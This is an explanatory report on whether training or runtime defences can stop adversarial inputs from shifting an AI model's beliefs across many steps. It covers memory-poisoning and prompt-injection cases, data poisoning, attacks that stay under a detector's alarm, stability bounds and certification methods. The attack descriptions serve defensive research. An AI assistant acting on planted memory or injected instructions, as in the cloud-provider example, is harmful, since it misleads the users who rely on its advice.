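# Can defences stop an adversarial perturbation from shifting a model's beliefs over time?

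## What it means to shift a model's beliefs over time

Many AI assistants now save facts about a user and read them back in later conversations. A hostile text can therefore affect an assistant's answers long after the assistant has read it. Microsoft (2026) gives an invented example. A company's finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. A hidden instruction in the button's link makes the assistant save to its memory the claim that one particular cloud provider is the best choice for large firms. Weeks later, in a conversation that contains no attack, the finance chief asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers. It strongly recommends the provider named in its memory, and the company commits millions to a contract.

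The finance chief is hypothetical, but Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links sent by email over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and that most demonstrations still come from security researchers.

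Stored memory is one way a hostile input can keep affecting a model after the input is gone. This can also happen in any model that keeps updating its state, because the altered state feeds into the next step. Whether a defence can reliably prevent this, in training or while the model runs, depends a good deal on what "belief", "prevent" and "reliably" mean.

### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's belief is what it represents as true or favours, measured by its stated answers, its probabilities or its actions. The word does not imply an inner life. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a practical reason to use it. They put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to nine language models about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science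 experiments. For each case, they inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses, then used that number to predict its other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were much less accurate for weak models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. The predictive result is enough for the study of defences, because it means that an attacker who shifts a model's inferred degree of belief may change many outputs at once.

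The three measures can disagree for several reasons. One is that a stated probability is another output, and it may leave out information that drives the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability included all the information the model had, also knowing the action should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, although only slightly for the strongest models.

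A model can also have information and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-20b through a maze drawn in text. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. They chose these as illustrations, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. A model's stated beliefs and its actions can also shift by different amounts. When Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5's stated answers changed more often than its choices of action, while the reverse was true for Claude 4 Sonnet. Testing a defence only by asking the model what it thinks could therefore miss a change in what it does.

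Two beliefs with the same probability can also differ in stability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares beliefs that a model gives the same probability but that get different amounts of support from the rest of what it represents. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them repeatedly.

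### The update, and the four places that carry a belief

Write b(t) for the model's belief at step t and x(t) for the input it receives then. An update is one step in which the model's state changes after new input:

b(t+1) = F(b(t), x(t))

F stands for whatever the system does with the input. For instance, in the guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. In this game, b(t) is a set of probabilities over the candidate objects, and it can change between turns even if no answer contradicts an earlier one.

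A belief shift is the difference between the belief a model holds after hostile input and the one it would have held without it. To measure it, one runs the model twice on inputs that are identical except for the hostile ones, and takes the distance d(t) between the two beliefs at each step. The comparison run is needed because beliefs can change without an attacker. Geng and colleagues found that some models changed their political answers after reading long documents. Beliefs also vary by chance. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to take. A fair test therefore needs many runs with the attack and many without it.

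A belief can persist between steps in four places. The first is the hidden state of a recurrent network, a list of numbers that the network rewrites as it reads each item in a sequence. This case is the easiest to analyse because F is an explicit mathematical function. The hidden state disappears when the run ends.

In a chatbot, the conversation text carries the model's beliefs from one reply to the next. The model reads the conversation so far before writing each reply, so updating those beliefs means adding text. A hostile sentence and the model's response to it stay in the text word for word until the conversation ends or the software trims them.

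Stored memory outlives the conversation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write its update as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where M is the memory, U is what the user supplies (a question plus, say, a web page) and W is the mechanism that decides what to save. In a later session the user supplies something new, U′, and the assistant answers

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R picks out the relevant memories and G generates the reply. The hostile page appears nowhere in the second formula except through M′. Memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store hostile content that it retrieves in later sessions, has to succeed three times over: W must save the false item, R must retrieve it, and G must act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues got attacks through all three stages on current assistants. A defender, on the other hand, needs to break only one of them.

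Finally, a shift can be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Every conversation with the model uses the same weights, so the shift can reach every user. Attackers usually cause it by data poisoning, which means placing hostile examples in the training data. Each training step updates the weights, and only further training or replacing the model will change the result.

Information can also move between these places. A sentence in a conversation can end up in memory, and if a company trains on its users' conversations, the same sentence can influence the weights.

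### Perturbations and attackers

Research on hostile inputs to deep networks took off after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that small changes to a correctly classified image could make a network give it a wrong label of the researchers' choosing. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was usually too small to see. Random noise was far less effective. Networks still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits that noise had made barely readable to a person, but none of the digits with much smaller, deliberately chosen changes. Many of these "adversarial examples" also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks, which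 lets many tiny changes add up when each pushes the same way, and also used such examples for training. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presented single fixed patterns that misled a network on most natural images. This report uses "adversarial perturbation" more broadly to mean any change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to alter the model's output or state, whether by altering numbers, inserting text or altering training data. This includes prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in text that a language model reads while doing its task.

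The effect over time depends on how often the attacker can act. A single perturbation alters the input at one step, and everything afterwards depends on how F handles the shift that remains. A repeated perturbation alters the input many times, perhaps by too little to notice each time, and the model then has to undo old shifts faster than new ones arrive.

The timing of the attacker's decisions also matters. Someone who applies a universal pattern chooses it in advance. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, watches the system and chooses each move accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "adaptive" mainly for attackers who tailor their method to a defence's design and devote considerable resources to doing so. In a sequence, the attacker may also react between steps. An attacker can have one of these abilities without the other. The attacker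 that Pulipaka and colleagues study refines a hostile document beforehand with an automated search, but is absent from the later conversation and cannot respond to it.

All such assumptions belong to the threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker can change and see and what resources they can use. Without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is too vague to check. Pulipaka and colleagues state theirs fully. Their attacker controls one outside document and cannot see the weights, the assistant's standing instructions or the contents of its memory. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker sees the model's internals and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees outputs with their numerical scores, and at the lowest, only the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute,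 also sorts attacks by whether they happen while the model is learning or after its release.

### What it would take to stop a shift

Robust training changes a model's weights so that it resists hostile inputs. Developers train the model on such inputs or against worst-case bounds. Inference-time defences act while the model runs, without changing the weights. They can filter incoming text, add noise to blur a small perturbation, or reset the model's state.

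The evidence for either sort may be a test or a proof. In a test, people attack the defence and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a result by more than a stated amount. It covers even attacks within that model that nobody has thought of yet. Tests are much more common. NIST observes that many advances in protecting these systems are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, and that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on.

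"Stopping" a shift can mean three different things:

- No shift occurs: d(t) = 0 at every step.
- The shift stays under a bound: d(t) never exceeds some stated amount ε, however long the sequence runs.
- The shift fades: d(t) may be large at first but falls towards zero.

If no shift occurs, the other two conditions hold trivially. Otherwise they are independent of each other. A bounded shift may last forever, and a fading one may cause harm before it fades. For example, an agent may make a payment at step three because of a shifted belief that recovers by step twenty. A bound protects an action only when the belief is far enough from the point at which the action changes. Suppose that an assistant should order a test whenever it puts the chance of disease above 33%, and that a defence limits any shift to five percentage points. An attacker could still trigger the test for a patient at 30%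 by raising the estimate to 35%, but could not do so for a patient at 10%.

"Reliably" adds the requirement that the result hold against the strongest attacker in the threat model, not just on average over a list of known attacks. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It also helps little if attacks merely require a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure in the strict sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day.

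A defence must also leave the model acceptably useful, which the easy solutions fail to do. If F(b, x) = b, no input ever shifts the model's beliefs, but the model also never learns that the meeting has moved to Tuesday. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) counts sensitivity to new information as something we should expect of anything that has beliefs. A reset has a milder version of the same fault, since it discards true information along with false. In principle, a model can be both firm and open to new information. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) borrows Taylor's account, on which an open-minded agent may hold strong beliefs if it will revise them when new evidence comes in. But hostile inputs aren't labelled as hostile, and an effective one looks like evidence.

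*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured how often models gave way to valid corrections and to misinformation. On general-knowledge questions, every model gave way to corrections more often than to misinformation, and corrections changed 93% of answers on average. The models were harder to persuade on safety questions, where corrections changed 54% of answers and misinformation changed 52%. Five of the seven open-source models gave way to misinformation more often than to corrections on these questions. This resistance is hardly a defence, because it blocks corrections about as often as misinformation. A defender needs selective updates, which change a model's beliefs a lot in response to good evidence and very little in response to hostile input. Telling the two apart requires judging either what the input says or where it came from.

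There are four positions on whether anyone can build such a defence. Some researchers want proof, and would constrain F so that a theorem limits the shift over many steps. Others would rely on robust training and filters, provided that strong attackers have tried to beat them and mostly failed. Sceptics reply that no such defence is reliable, because an adaptive attacker with enough time will find a way round it. A fourth group would focus on stored memory, controlling what a system may save, retrieve and act on, even if the model itself is easy to fool.

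## How a perturbation grows or fades across repeated updates

How long a belief shift lasts depends mainly on how much of an existing difference between two beliefs the update F carries forward and how strongly F reacts to a difference between two inputs. Given a number for each, we can use simple algebra to calculate the worst-case shift after any number of steps. Many proofs about networks with a hidden state build on this calculation.

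### The error recursion

Call the belief and input in the attacked run b′ and x′, and those in the clean run b and x. Suppose that the attacker can change each input by at most ε. After the next update, the distance between the two beliefs is

d(t+1) = |F(b′, x′) − F(b, x)|

Now imagine a third update, F(b, x′), which starts from the clean belief but reads the hostile input. A detour through this third point cannot be shorter than the direct path, so

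d(t+1) ≤ |F(b′, x′) − F(b, x′)| + |F(b, x′) − F(b, x)|

Only the beliefs differ in the first term, and only the inputs differ in the second. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. Let ρ be that factor for the belief and L the factor for the new input. The first term is then at most ρd(t), and the second at most Lε. If e(t) is the largest value that d(t) can take under this threat model, then

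e(t+1) ≤ ρe(t) + Lε

Repeating this for T steps gives

e(T) ≤ ρ^T e(0) + Lε(1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ)

The first part is what remains of any initial shift. The second is the accumulated effect of new hostile inputs, which equals T × Lε when ρ = 1.

When ρ is below 1, the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two beliefs closer together if they receive the same input. The table gives the largest possible shift after 50 updates when Lε = 0.01 and the two runs start identical.

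| ρ | Hostile input at the first step only | Hostile input at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00006 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 11.6 |

At ρ = 0.9, a single perturbation loses half its effect about every seven steps. Under a repeated attack, the shift does not fade, but it never exceeds Lε/(1 − ρ) = 0.1, however long the attack lasts. At ρ = 1, a single perturbation can keep its full effect forever, and repeated ones can add up without limit. At ρ = 1.1, a single perturbation at the start can eventually cause a larger shift than 50 perturbations could at ρ = 1.

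These are upper bounds, so a shift can grow when ρ is above 1 but does not have to. The value of ρ is set by the worst pair of beliefs and the worst input, which the model may never encounter. The derivation does not depend on how the attacker chooses each change, so the bounds hold even against an attacker who watches every step and adapts, provided that each change stays within ε.

### Why an ideal observer has ρ = 1

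One might expect a good reasoner to have a ρ below 1. But an ideal Bayesian observer of a fixed fact does not, and this is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and rises as p rises. In this form, Bayes' rule is addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[P(x if true)/P(x if false)]

The last term measures how much better the observation x fits the claim than its denial. Two observers who start with different log-odds and see the same evidence add the same numbers, so the gap between them never changes. This is sensible when the fact cannot change, since last year's evidence is then worth as much as today's.

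It also means that small biases add up. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to the log-odds at each observation and the honest evidence is neutral overall. The first observation moves a prior of 50% to 52.5%, which would be hard to notice. After 50 observations the log-odds are 5, and the observer puts the probability of the false claim at about 99.3%. A single forged observation that added 5 to the log-odds would have had the same effect.

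Honest evidence can outweigh such a bias, although it can't remove it. Suppose each honest observation adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the truth and the attacker subtracts 0.1 each time. After 50 observations the log-odds are 5 instead of 10, but the observer still gives the truth a probability of 99.3%, against 99.995% without the attack. If the attacker could subtract 0.3 each time, the probability of the truth would fall to 0.7%, and more such observations would lower it further.

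### Limiting what one observation can do

If old shifts don't fade, a defender can try to make each new one smaller. The simplest method is to cap how far any one observation can move the log-odds. Suppose 50 honest observations worth 0.2 each have brought an observer's log-odds for a claim to 10, and an attacker then forges one that looks a million times likelier if the claim is false. Without a cap, the forgery subtracts 13.8, which takes the log-odds to −3.8 and the probability from near certainty to about 2%. With a cap of 0.5, the log-odds only fall to 9.5, and the observer is still 99.99% sure.

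With a cap of c, an attacker who controls k observations can shift the log-odds by at most 2ck, however extreme the forgeries are, because each forgery can at most turn an observation worth +c into one worth −c. The cap leaves ρ at 1, though, so it slows the accumulation without ending it. It has no effect on the attacker who adds 0.1 at a time, since 0.1 is already under the cap.

Capping the weight of each observation also weakens strong honest evidence. If a real observation is a million times more likely under one hypothesis than another, a capped observer counts it as a log-likelihood ratio (natural log) of only 0.5, and needs 28 such observations to reach the conclusion that one should have justified.

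Generalised Bayesian updating offers a wider choice of such rules. It replaces the log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule with another score of how well each hypothesis fits the observation. One version multiplies every log-likelihood ratio by a weight below 1. A weight of one half would cut the attacker's total in the example from 5 to 2.5 and the final probability from 99.3% to 92.4%. But it would also halve all the honest evidence, so an attacker whose bias is stronger than that evidence would still eventually shift the model to the false belief. Other versions reduce the weight only for observations that are implausible under the model's current beliefs. They can remove almost all the influence of an extreme forgery. However, if an attacker has already shifted the model to a false belief, true observations will be implausible under that belief and will be discounted too.

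Engineers face the same choice in robust filtering. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object with noisy sensors, predicts the next sensor reading and then corrects its estimate:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − predicted reading)

The gain K is fixed or changes slowly, so the correction is proportional to the surprise, and one absurd reading can make the estimate very wrong. A robust filter caps the surprise or gives large surprises less weight, but it then responds late when the object really swerves.

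### Staying under the alarm

Many filters also have a detector that raises an alarm when readings differ too much from predictions. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Control Systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) asked when an attacker can completely defeat a filter with such a detector. Their attacker knows how the system works and controls some of its sensors. The attack succeeds completely if it can push the filter's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth while changing the differences between readings and predictions by no more than a small fixed amount.

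They proved that such an attack exists exactly when the system has a direction of motion v that meets three conditions:

- The system's own dynamics do not shrink a displacement along v. In mathematical terms, v is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue has a size of at least 1.
- A displacement along v shows up only in sensors that the attacker controls.
- The attacker can use false readings to steer the filter's error into that direction.

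A filter tracks a car using one position sensor and one speed sensor. If the estimated position is 100 metres off and the estimated speed is right, the predicted position a second later will also be 100 metres off, so the dynamics do not shrink the error. An attacker who controls the position sensor can make its readings drift by ten centimetres per step. The filter shifts its estimate towards each false reading, so the next false reading differs little from its prediction. After a thousand steps the estimate is about 100 metres off. An attacker who controls only the speed sensor can't do this, because the position sensor's correct readings would reveal any large error. A second, trustworthy position sensor would also block the attack on the first one.

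The shift has no ceiling here, even though errors in a well-designed Kalman filter with honest sensors fade, which makes its ρ effectively below 1. The error recursion gives a ceiling proportional to ε, the difference between the hostile input and the honest one, and here that difference grows without limit. The detector limits only the distance between the input and what the filter expects, and each successful shift changes what the filter expects. A defence that rejects surprising inputs therefore doesn't supply the bound on ε that the theorem needs.

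### Stability theorems for recurrent networks

For a recurrent network, F is an explicit function of the weights, so one can try to prove that ρ is below 1. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, did this for a robot that takes a series of pictures and works out which of m environments it is in. They call a network stable if its update contracts the hidden state by some factor λ below 1. If κ is the Lipschitz constant for the input, the hidden states of the clean and attacked runs differ after t steps by at most

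κ(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ) × the largest change to any input

This is the error recursion again, with λ for ρ, κ for L and no initial difference. Liu and colleagues then carry the bound through to the network's final probabilities, which they call its belief vector. Two more operations lie on the way: multiplication by the output weights W, and the softmax function, which turns m scores into probabilities. They give softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1/√m. That is too small when there are more than four classes, because softmax can pass on up to half of a difference in scores however many classes there are. With ½ in its place, the belief shift is at most

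κ‖W‖/(2(1 − λ)) × the largest change to any input

The network's answer cannot change if this bound is less than the distance from its clean belief to the nearest belief that would give a different answer. For example, let κ and ‖W‖ both be 1 and let that distance be 0.2. At λ = 0.9, the answer is safe against any changes smaller than 0.04 per input. At λ = 0.99, where the network forgets ten times more slowly, it is guaranteed safe only against changes smaller than 0.004 per input.

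Control theorists use a more general property called incremental input-to-state stability. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, define it by comparing two runs, a and b, of the same system. The property holds if, for any starting states and any inputs,

‖state a − state b‖ at step k ≤ β(initial difference, k) + γ(largest input difference so far)

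Here β falls to zero as k grows, and γ is zero when the inputs are identical and rises as they move apart. In the error recursion, β was ρ^T e(0) and γ was at most Lε/(1 − ρ). The general version does not require a fixed rate of fading, so a shift may grow before it fades. It is also stronger than ordinary input-to-state stability, which guarantees only that bounded inputs keep the state bounded, so two runs can still stay apart forever.

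Bonassi and colleagues collect conditions that guarantee the incremental property for several kinds of recurrent network, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which use learned "gates" to control what they keep and what they overwrite. Each condition is an inequality on the weights, so a developer can penalise violations during training and check at the end that it holds. The inequality also yields a γ, though usually a loose one. They suggest estimating a tighter γ from a large set of simulated runs, but an attacker may find a worse run than any in the set.

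A penalty encourages stability during training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead describe a set of networks whose members are all provably stable, and keep the weights inside that set throughout training. They distinguish two guarantees. The first is that the network forgets its starting state. A network can do this and still react violently to small changes in its input, since ρ and L are separate quantities. The second guarantee therefore limits the total effect of input changes over a whole sequence. If two runs start from the same state, then

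total squared output difference ≤ γ² × total squared input difference

where γ is now a single number. If the attacker changes every input by at most ε, the root-mean-square output difference is at most γε, however long the sequence runs. Individual outputs may differ by more. The networks in their demonstration had ten-dimensional states and modelled four weights joined by springs, and training took about twice as long per pass through the data as for an LSTM.

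These theorems all concern networks that update a hidden state of fixed size. They do not carry over directly to attention, which most chatbots use to read a conversation, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

A valid bound may still be too loose to be useful. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. Curved functions make these networks hard to bound, so the method encloses each curve between two straight lines, or between two planes where gates multiply one quantity by another. It then works back from the output to the first input to obtain linear upper and lower bounds on each class's score. Finally, it searches for the largest ε at which the lower bound for the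 correct class is still above the upper bound for every other class.

Ko and colleagues tried this on networks that read images of handwritten digits piece by piece, and compared the certified ε with the size of the change that an actual attack needed. For a simple recurrent network with 32 hidden units reading each image in four steps, the certified ε averaged 0.019 and the attack needed an average change of 0.256. With 14 steps, the averages were 0.0083 and 0.289. The true threshold lies between the two values, so the uncertainty grew from a factor of about 13 to about 35 as the sequence became longer. The 32-unit LSTMs showed a similar pattern. The calculation was also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 examples with a four-step LSTM and a day with a 14-step one, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

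In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave an LSTM the pen movements that draw a digit and certified each movement separately. Later movements tended to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues explain that an early change affects the overall shape more because it moves everything drawn after it. If so, early perturbations matter most in this case, but part of the pattern may come from the method, since bounds on early inputs pass through more steps and can become looser.

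How loose the bounds are depends largely on how developers train the network. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a cruder technique called interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the range of each result from the ranges that feed into it. They also trained networks to make the worst case within those ranges as mild as possible. Their attacker could replace any words in a film review with similar words. The bounds certified none of the reviews for an LSTM with ordinary training. When the LSTM was trained against the bounds, they certified correct answers on 63.0% of reviews, and the best attack left 64.7% correct, so there was almost no gap between what could be proved and what the attack could achieve. Jia and colleagues still got better results with a network that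 wasn't recurrent, and suggest that looseness can build up along the LSTM's long chain of calculations.

They also built a small task to test whether a certified network could remember anything. An LSTM read a sequence of three to ten words and had to classify whether the first and last were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After robust training, the network had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so it provably remembered the first word through as many as eight words chosen by the attacker. The task is easier than a real conversation because the sequences are short and the attacker can't change the first or last word. But it shows that a network can resist an attack without forgetting everything it has read.

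More recent bounds are tighter, at least for small networks. Bonassi and colleagues had noted that existing methods for bounding Lipschitz constants worked only for networks without recurrence. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, extended one of those methods to recurrent networks by treating each time step as a separate layer. They trained 100 recurrent networks to predict water levels in three connected tanks, with a penalty to keep the recurrent weights stable. For sequences of 1 to 100 steps, they calculated a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and compared it with the worst case found by a search. The bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences.

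The constant fell at first, then levelled off after about ten steps as the effect of the starting state faded. In the worst case the search found for 100 steps, the two input sequences were the same until near the end. If a network forgets, an attacker should act late, because earlier changes have little effect on the final answer. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that without stability, no bound can hold for every sequence length.

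They also tested random pairs of inputs. Even ten million pairs gave a lower estimate of sensitivity than the deliberate search did, and the gap grew with sequence length. A developer who tests a network with random noise could easily conclude that it is safer than it is.

### Forgetting attacks and forgetting evidence

A low ρ makes old attacks fade, but it makes old evidence fade at the same rate. Consider an update that keeps a running average of noisy readings:

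b(t+1) = ρb(t) + (1 − ρ)x(t)

A high ρ averages over many readings and so gives a more precise estimate. If the noise in each reading is independent, the estimate ends up as precise as a plain average of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) readings.

| ρ | Steps until a false shift halves | Honest readings that the estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 |

For this update, the choice of ρ makes no difference in the long run against a persistent attacker, because L is 1 − ρ and the ceiling Lε/(1 − ρ) is therefore always ε. A lower ρ helps only if the attacker stops.

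The right rate of forgetting depends on how quickly the world changes. Suppose that the Bayesian observer's fact is no longer fixed and has a 5% chance of flipping between observations. The observer must then allow for its old evidence being out of date, and its ρ, measured in log-odds, is 0.9. An attacker who adds 0.1 at each observation can now raise the probability of a false claim only to about 71%, compared with 99.3% before. But honest evidence of the same strength also stops at 71%. This limit is correct if the fact may have flipped, but if the fact is fixed, the observer loses useful evidence by forgetting.

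In work on control systems, Bonassi and colleagues similarly warn that forcing a model to be stable is reasonable if the system it represents is stable, but may otherwise produce a poor model. A light switch, for instance, stays wherever someone last put it. A model that always converges to the same state under the same inputs can't represent the switch's position for long, because its state eventually stops depending on which way the switch was last flipped.

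The same limit applies to the word-memory task. Under a contraction with ρ = 0.9, up to 39% of the difference that the first word makes to the hidden state could remain after nine more words, and a network may still be able to read that. After 99 more words, at most 0.003% would remain. Jia and colleagues succeeded on sequences of up to ten words, so we can't tell from their result whether a contracting network could do the task at the length of a real document.

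Gates can relax the trade-off by letting a network forget some things faster than others. An LSTM multiplies its stored values by a "forget gate" and multiplies new information by an "input gate". When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the network can keep a fact through a long stretch of irrelevant text. But the network calculates both gates from the text it is reading, so an attacker who controls the text can influence what the network keeps. In newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, the target of recent attacks on hidden states, the amount retained also depends on the input. Jia and colleagues could rule out such interference in their small task because their bounds covered the gates along with everything else.

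## The case for proofs that hold over many steps

Supporters of proofs point to the record of tested defences. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the pattern in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Several teams trained agents to resist hostile observations, and other researchers then published strong adaptive attacks on such defences. Wu and colleagues want certificates "to end such repeated game between attackers and defenders". An attacker can beat a certificate only by doing something the threat model doesn't allow.

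Supporters can add that proof becomes more valuable as sequences get longer. An attacker with ten options at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible attacks, and no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof can often reduce a claim about all 50 steps to a calculation about one. The stability theorems for recurrent networks do this for updates that contract. Other certificates replace contraction with another condition, such as a limit on the attacker's total effort or on the share of hostile data.

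### Randomised smoothing

Many of these certificates build on randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The defender runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that the network gives answer A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies, and gives no other answer on more than a share pB. The most common answer is then still A after any change to the input smaller than

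R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. An attacker who changes the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and because the same network classifies both, its share of A answers can't fall far. The worst case is a network that answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, the share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). The rival answer's share can rise from pB to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50% at r = 0.64, the smallest shift that could change the majority.

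The distance is Euclidean, which means it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.64 lets the attacker change one pixel by 0.64 or every pixel by about 0.023.

The proof uses only the network's answers, so it works for a network of any size or design. Wu and colleagues express the same idea with Lipschitz constants. If a function's output always lies between Vmin and Vmax, averaging it over the noise gives a new function with a Lipschitz constant of at most

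(Vmax − Vmin)√(2/π)/σ

even if the original function jumps about wildly. A deep network with no useful Lipschitz bound of its own therefore gains one.

This takes computing time and reduces accuracy. The defender doesn't know the true pA and has to estimate it from samples. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies give answer A, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.993. At σ = 0.5, and taking pB as 1 − pA, that caps the certified radius at about 1.23. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 1.9. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also makes inputs harder to read, which lowers pA.

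### Why certificates for single steps don't add up

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and smoothing gives a radius for each one. If each of the attacker's changes is smaller than the radius at that step, no decision changes and the outcome is the same as without the attack. The guarantee no longer holds if a change exceeds the radius at even one step. If the radius is 0.64 at 99 steps and 0.05 at the other, a change of 0.06 at that step may alter the agent's action. The agent may then reach a situation that has no certified radius, because the defender calculated the remaining radii along the original path.

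In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) use Pong, a simple computer version of table tennis, to illustrate the problem. The agent's moves matter much more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when the ball is far away, so an adaptive attacker can save its effort for those moments. A per-step certificate is also needlessly strict at other moments, since one changed action voids the whole guarantee even if it doesn't affect the score.

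If a defence treats the whole episode as one long input and adds noise to all 100 observations, the standard proof fails against an adaptive attacker, as Kumar and colleagues explain. The proof requires the attacked cloud to be a shifted copy of the clean one, but the attacker's change at step two may depend on the noise at step one, which the agent can reveal through its action. Suppose the agent moves left whenever the first noise value is negative, and the attacker changes the second observation only after a move to the left. Only half of the cloud then shifts, so the formula for R no longer applies, because it relies on the overlap between two clouds of the same shape.

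### Certifying the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues solve this by certifying the total reward and letting individual actions change. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the noisy version. It does this once per step without taking a vote, so it needs hardly any extra computing time when it runs. The attacker has one budget B for the entire episode. If ε₁, ε₂ and so on are its changes to successive observations, then

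√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker may divide this budget as it likes and base each change on everything that has happened so far. Let p be the probability that an unattacked episode has some property, such as a total reward of at least 10. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any such attack the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the agent still succeeds in about 50% of episodes when B = 0.64, and in at least 74% when B = 0.32.

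This is the same formula as for a single input, so the attacker's ability to adapt doesn't weaken the guarantee. To prove it, Kumar and colleagues first show that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some fixed rule must do at least as much damage as the average over random choices. They then work backwards from the last step. Once everything earlier is settled, the remaining noise is spread equally in all directions, so only the size of a shift matters, not its direction. In the worst case, the attacker would therefore do as well by using the rest of its budget one step earlier, in a fixed direction. Repeating the argument moves the entire budget to the first observation, when there is no earlier noise to react to.

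The theorem lets the agent's behaviour depend on the whole history, so it also applies to agents with a hidden state or other memory. The certified property can be any yes-or-no fact about the episode, including whether the agent's belief at the end is correct, so the theorem can certify an agent against a lasting belief shift. Most of the agents in the experiments looked at several recent frames at once, so an adversarial change to one frame influenced several decisions, but the proof counts that change only once. However, Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter frames the agent has already stored.

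### What a fixed budget allows over a long sequence

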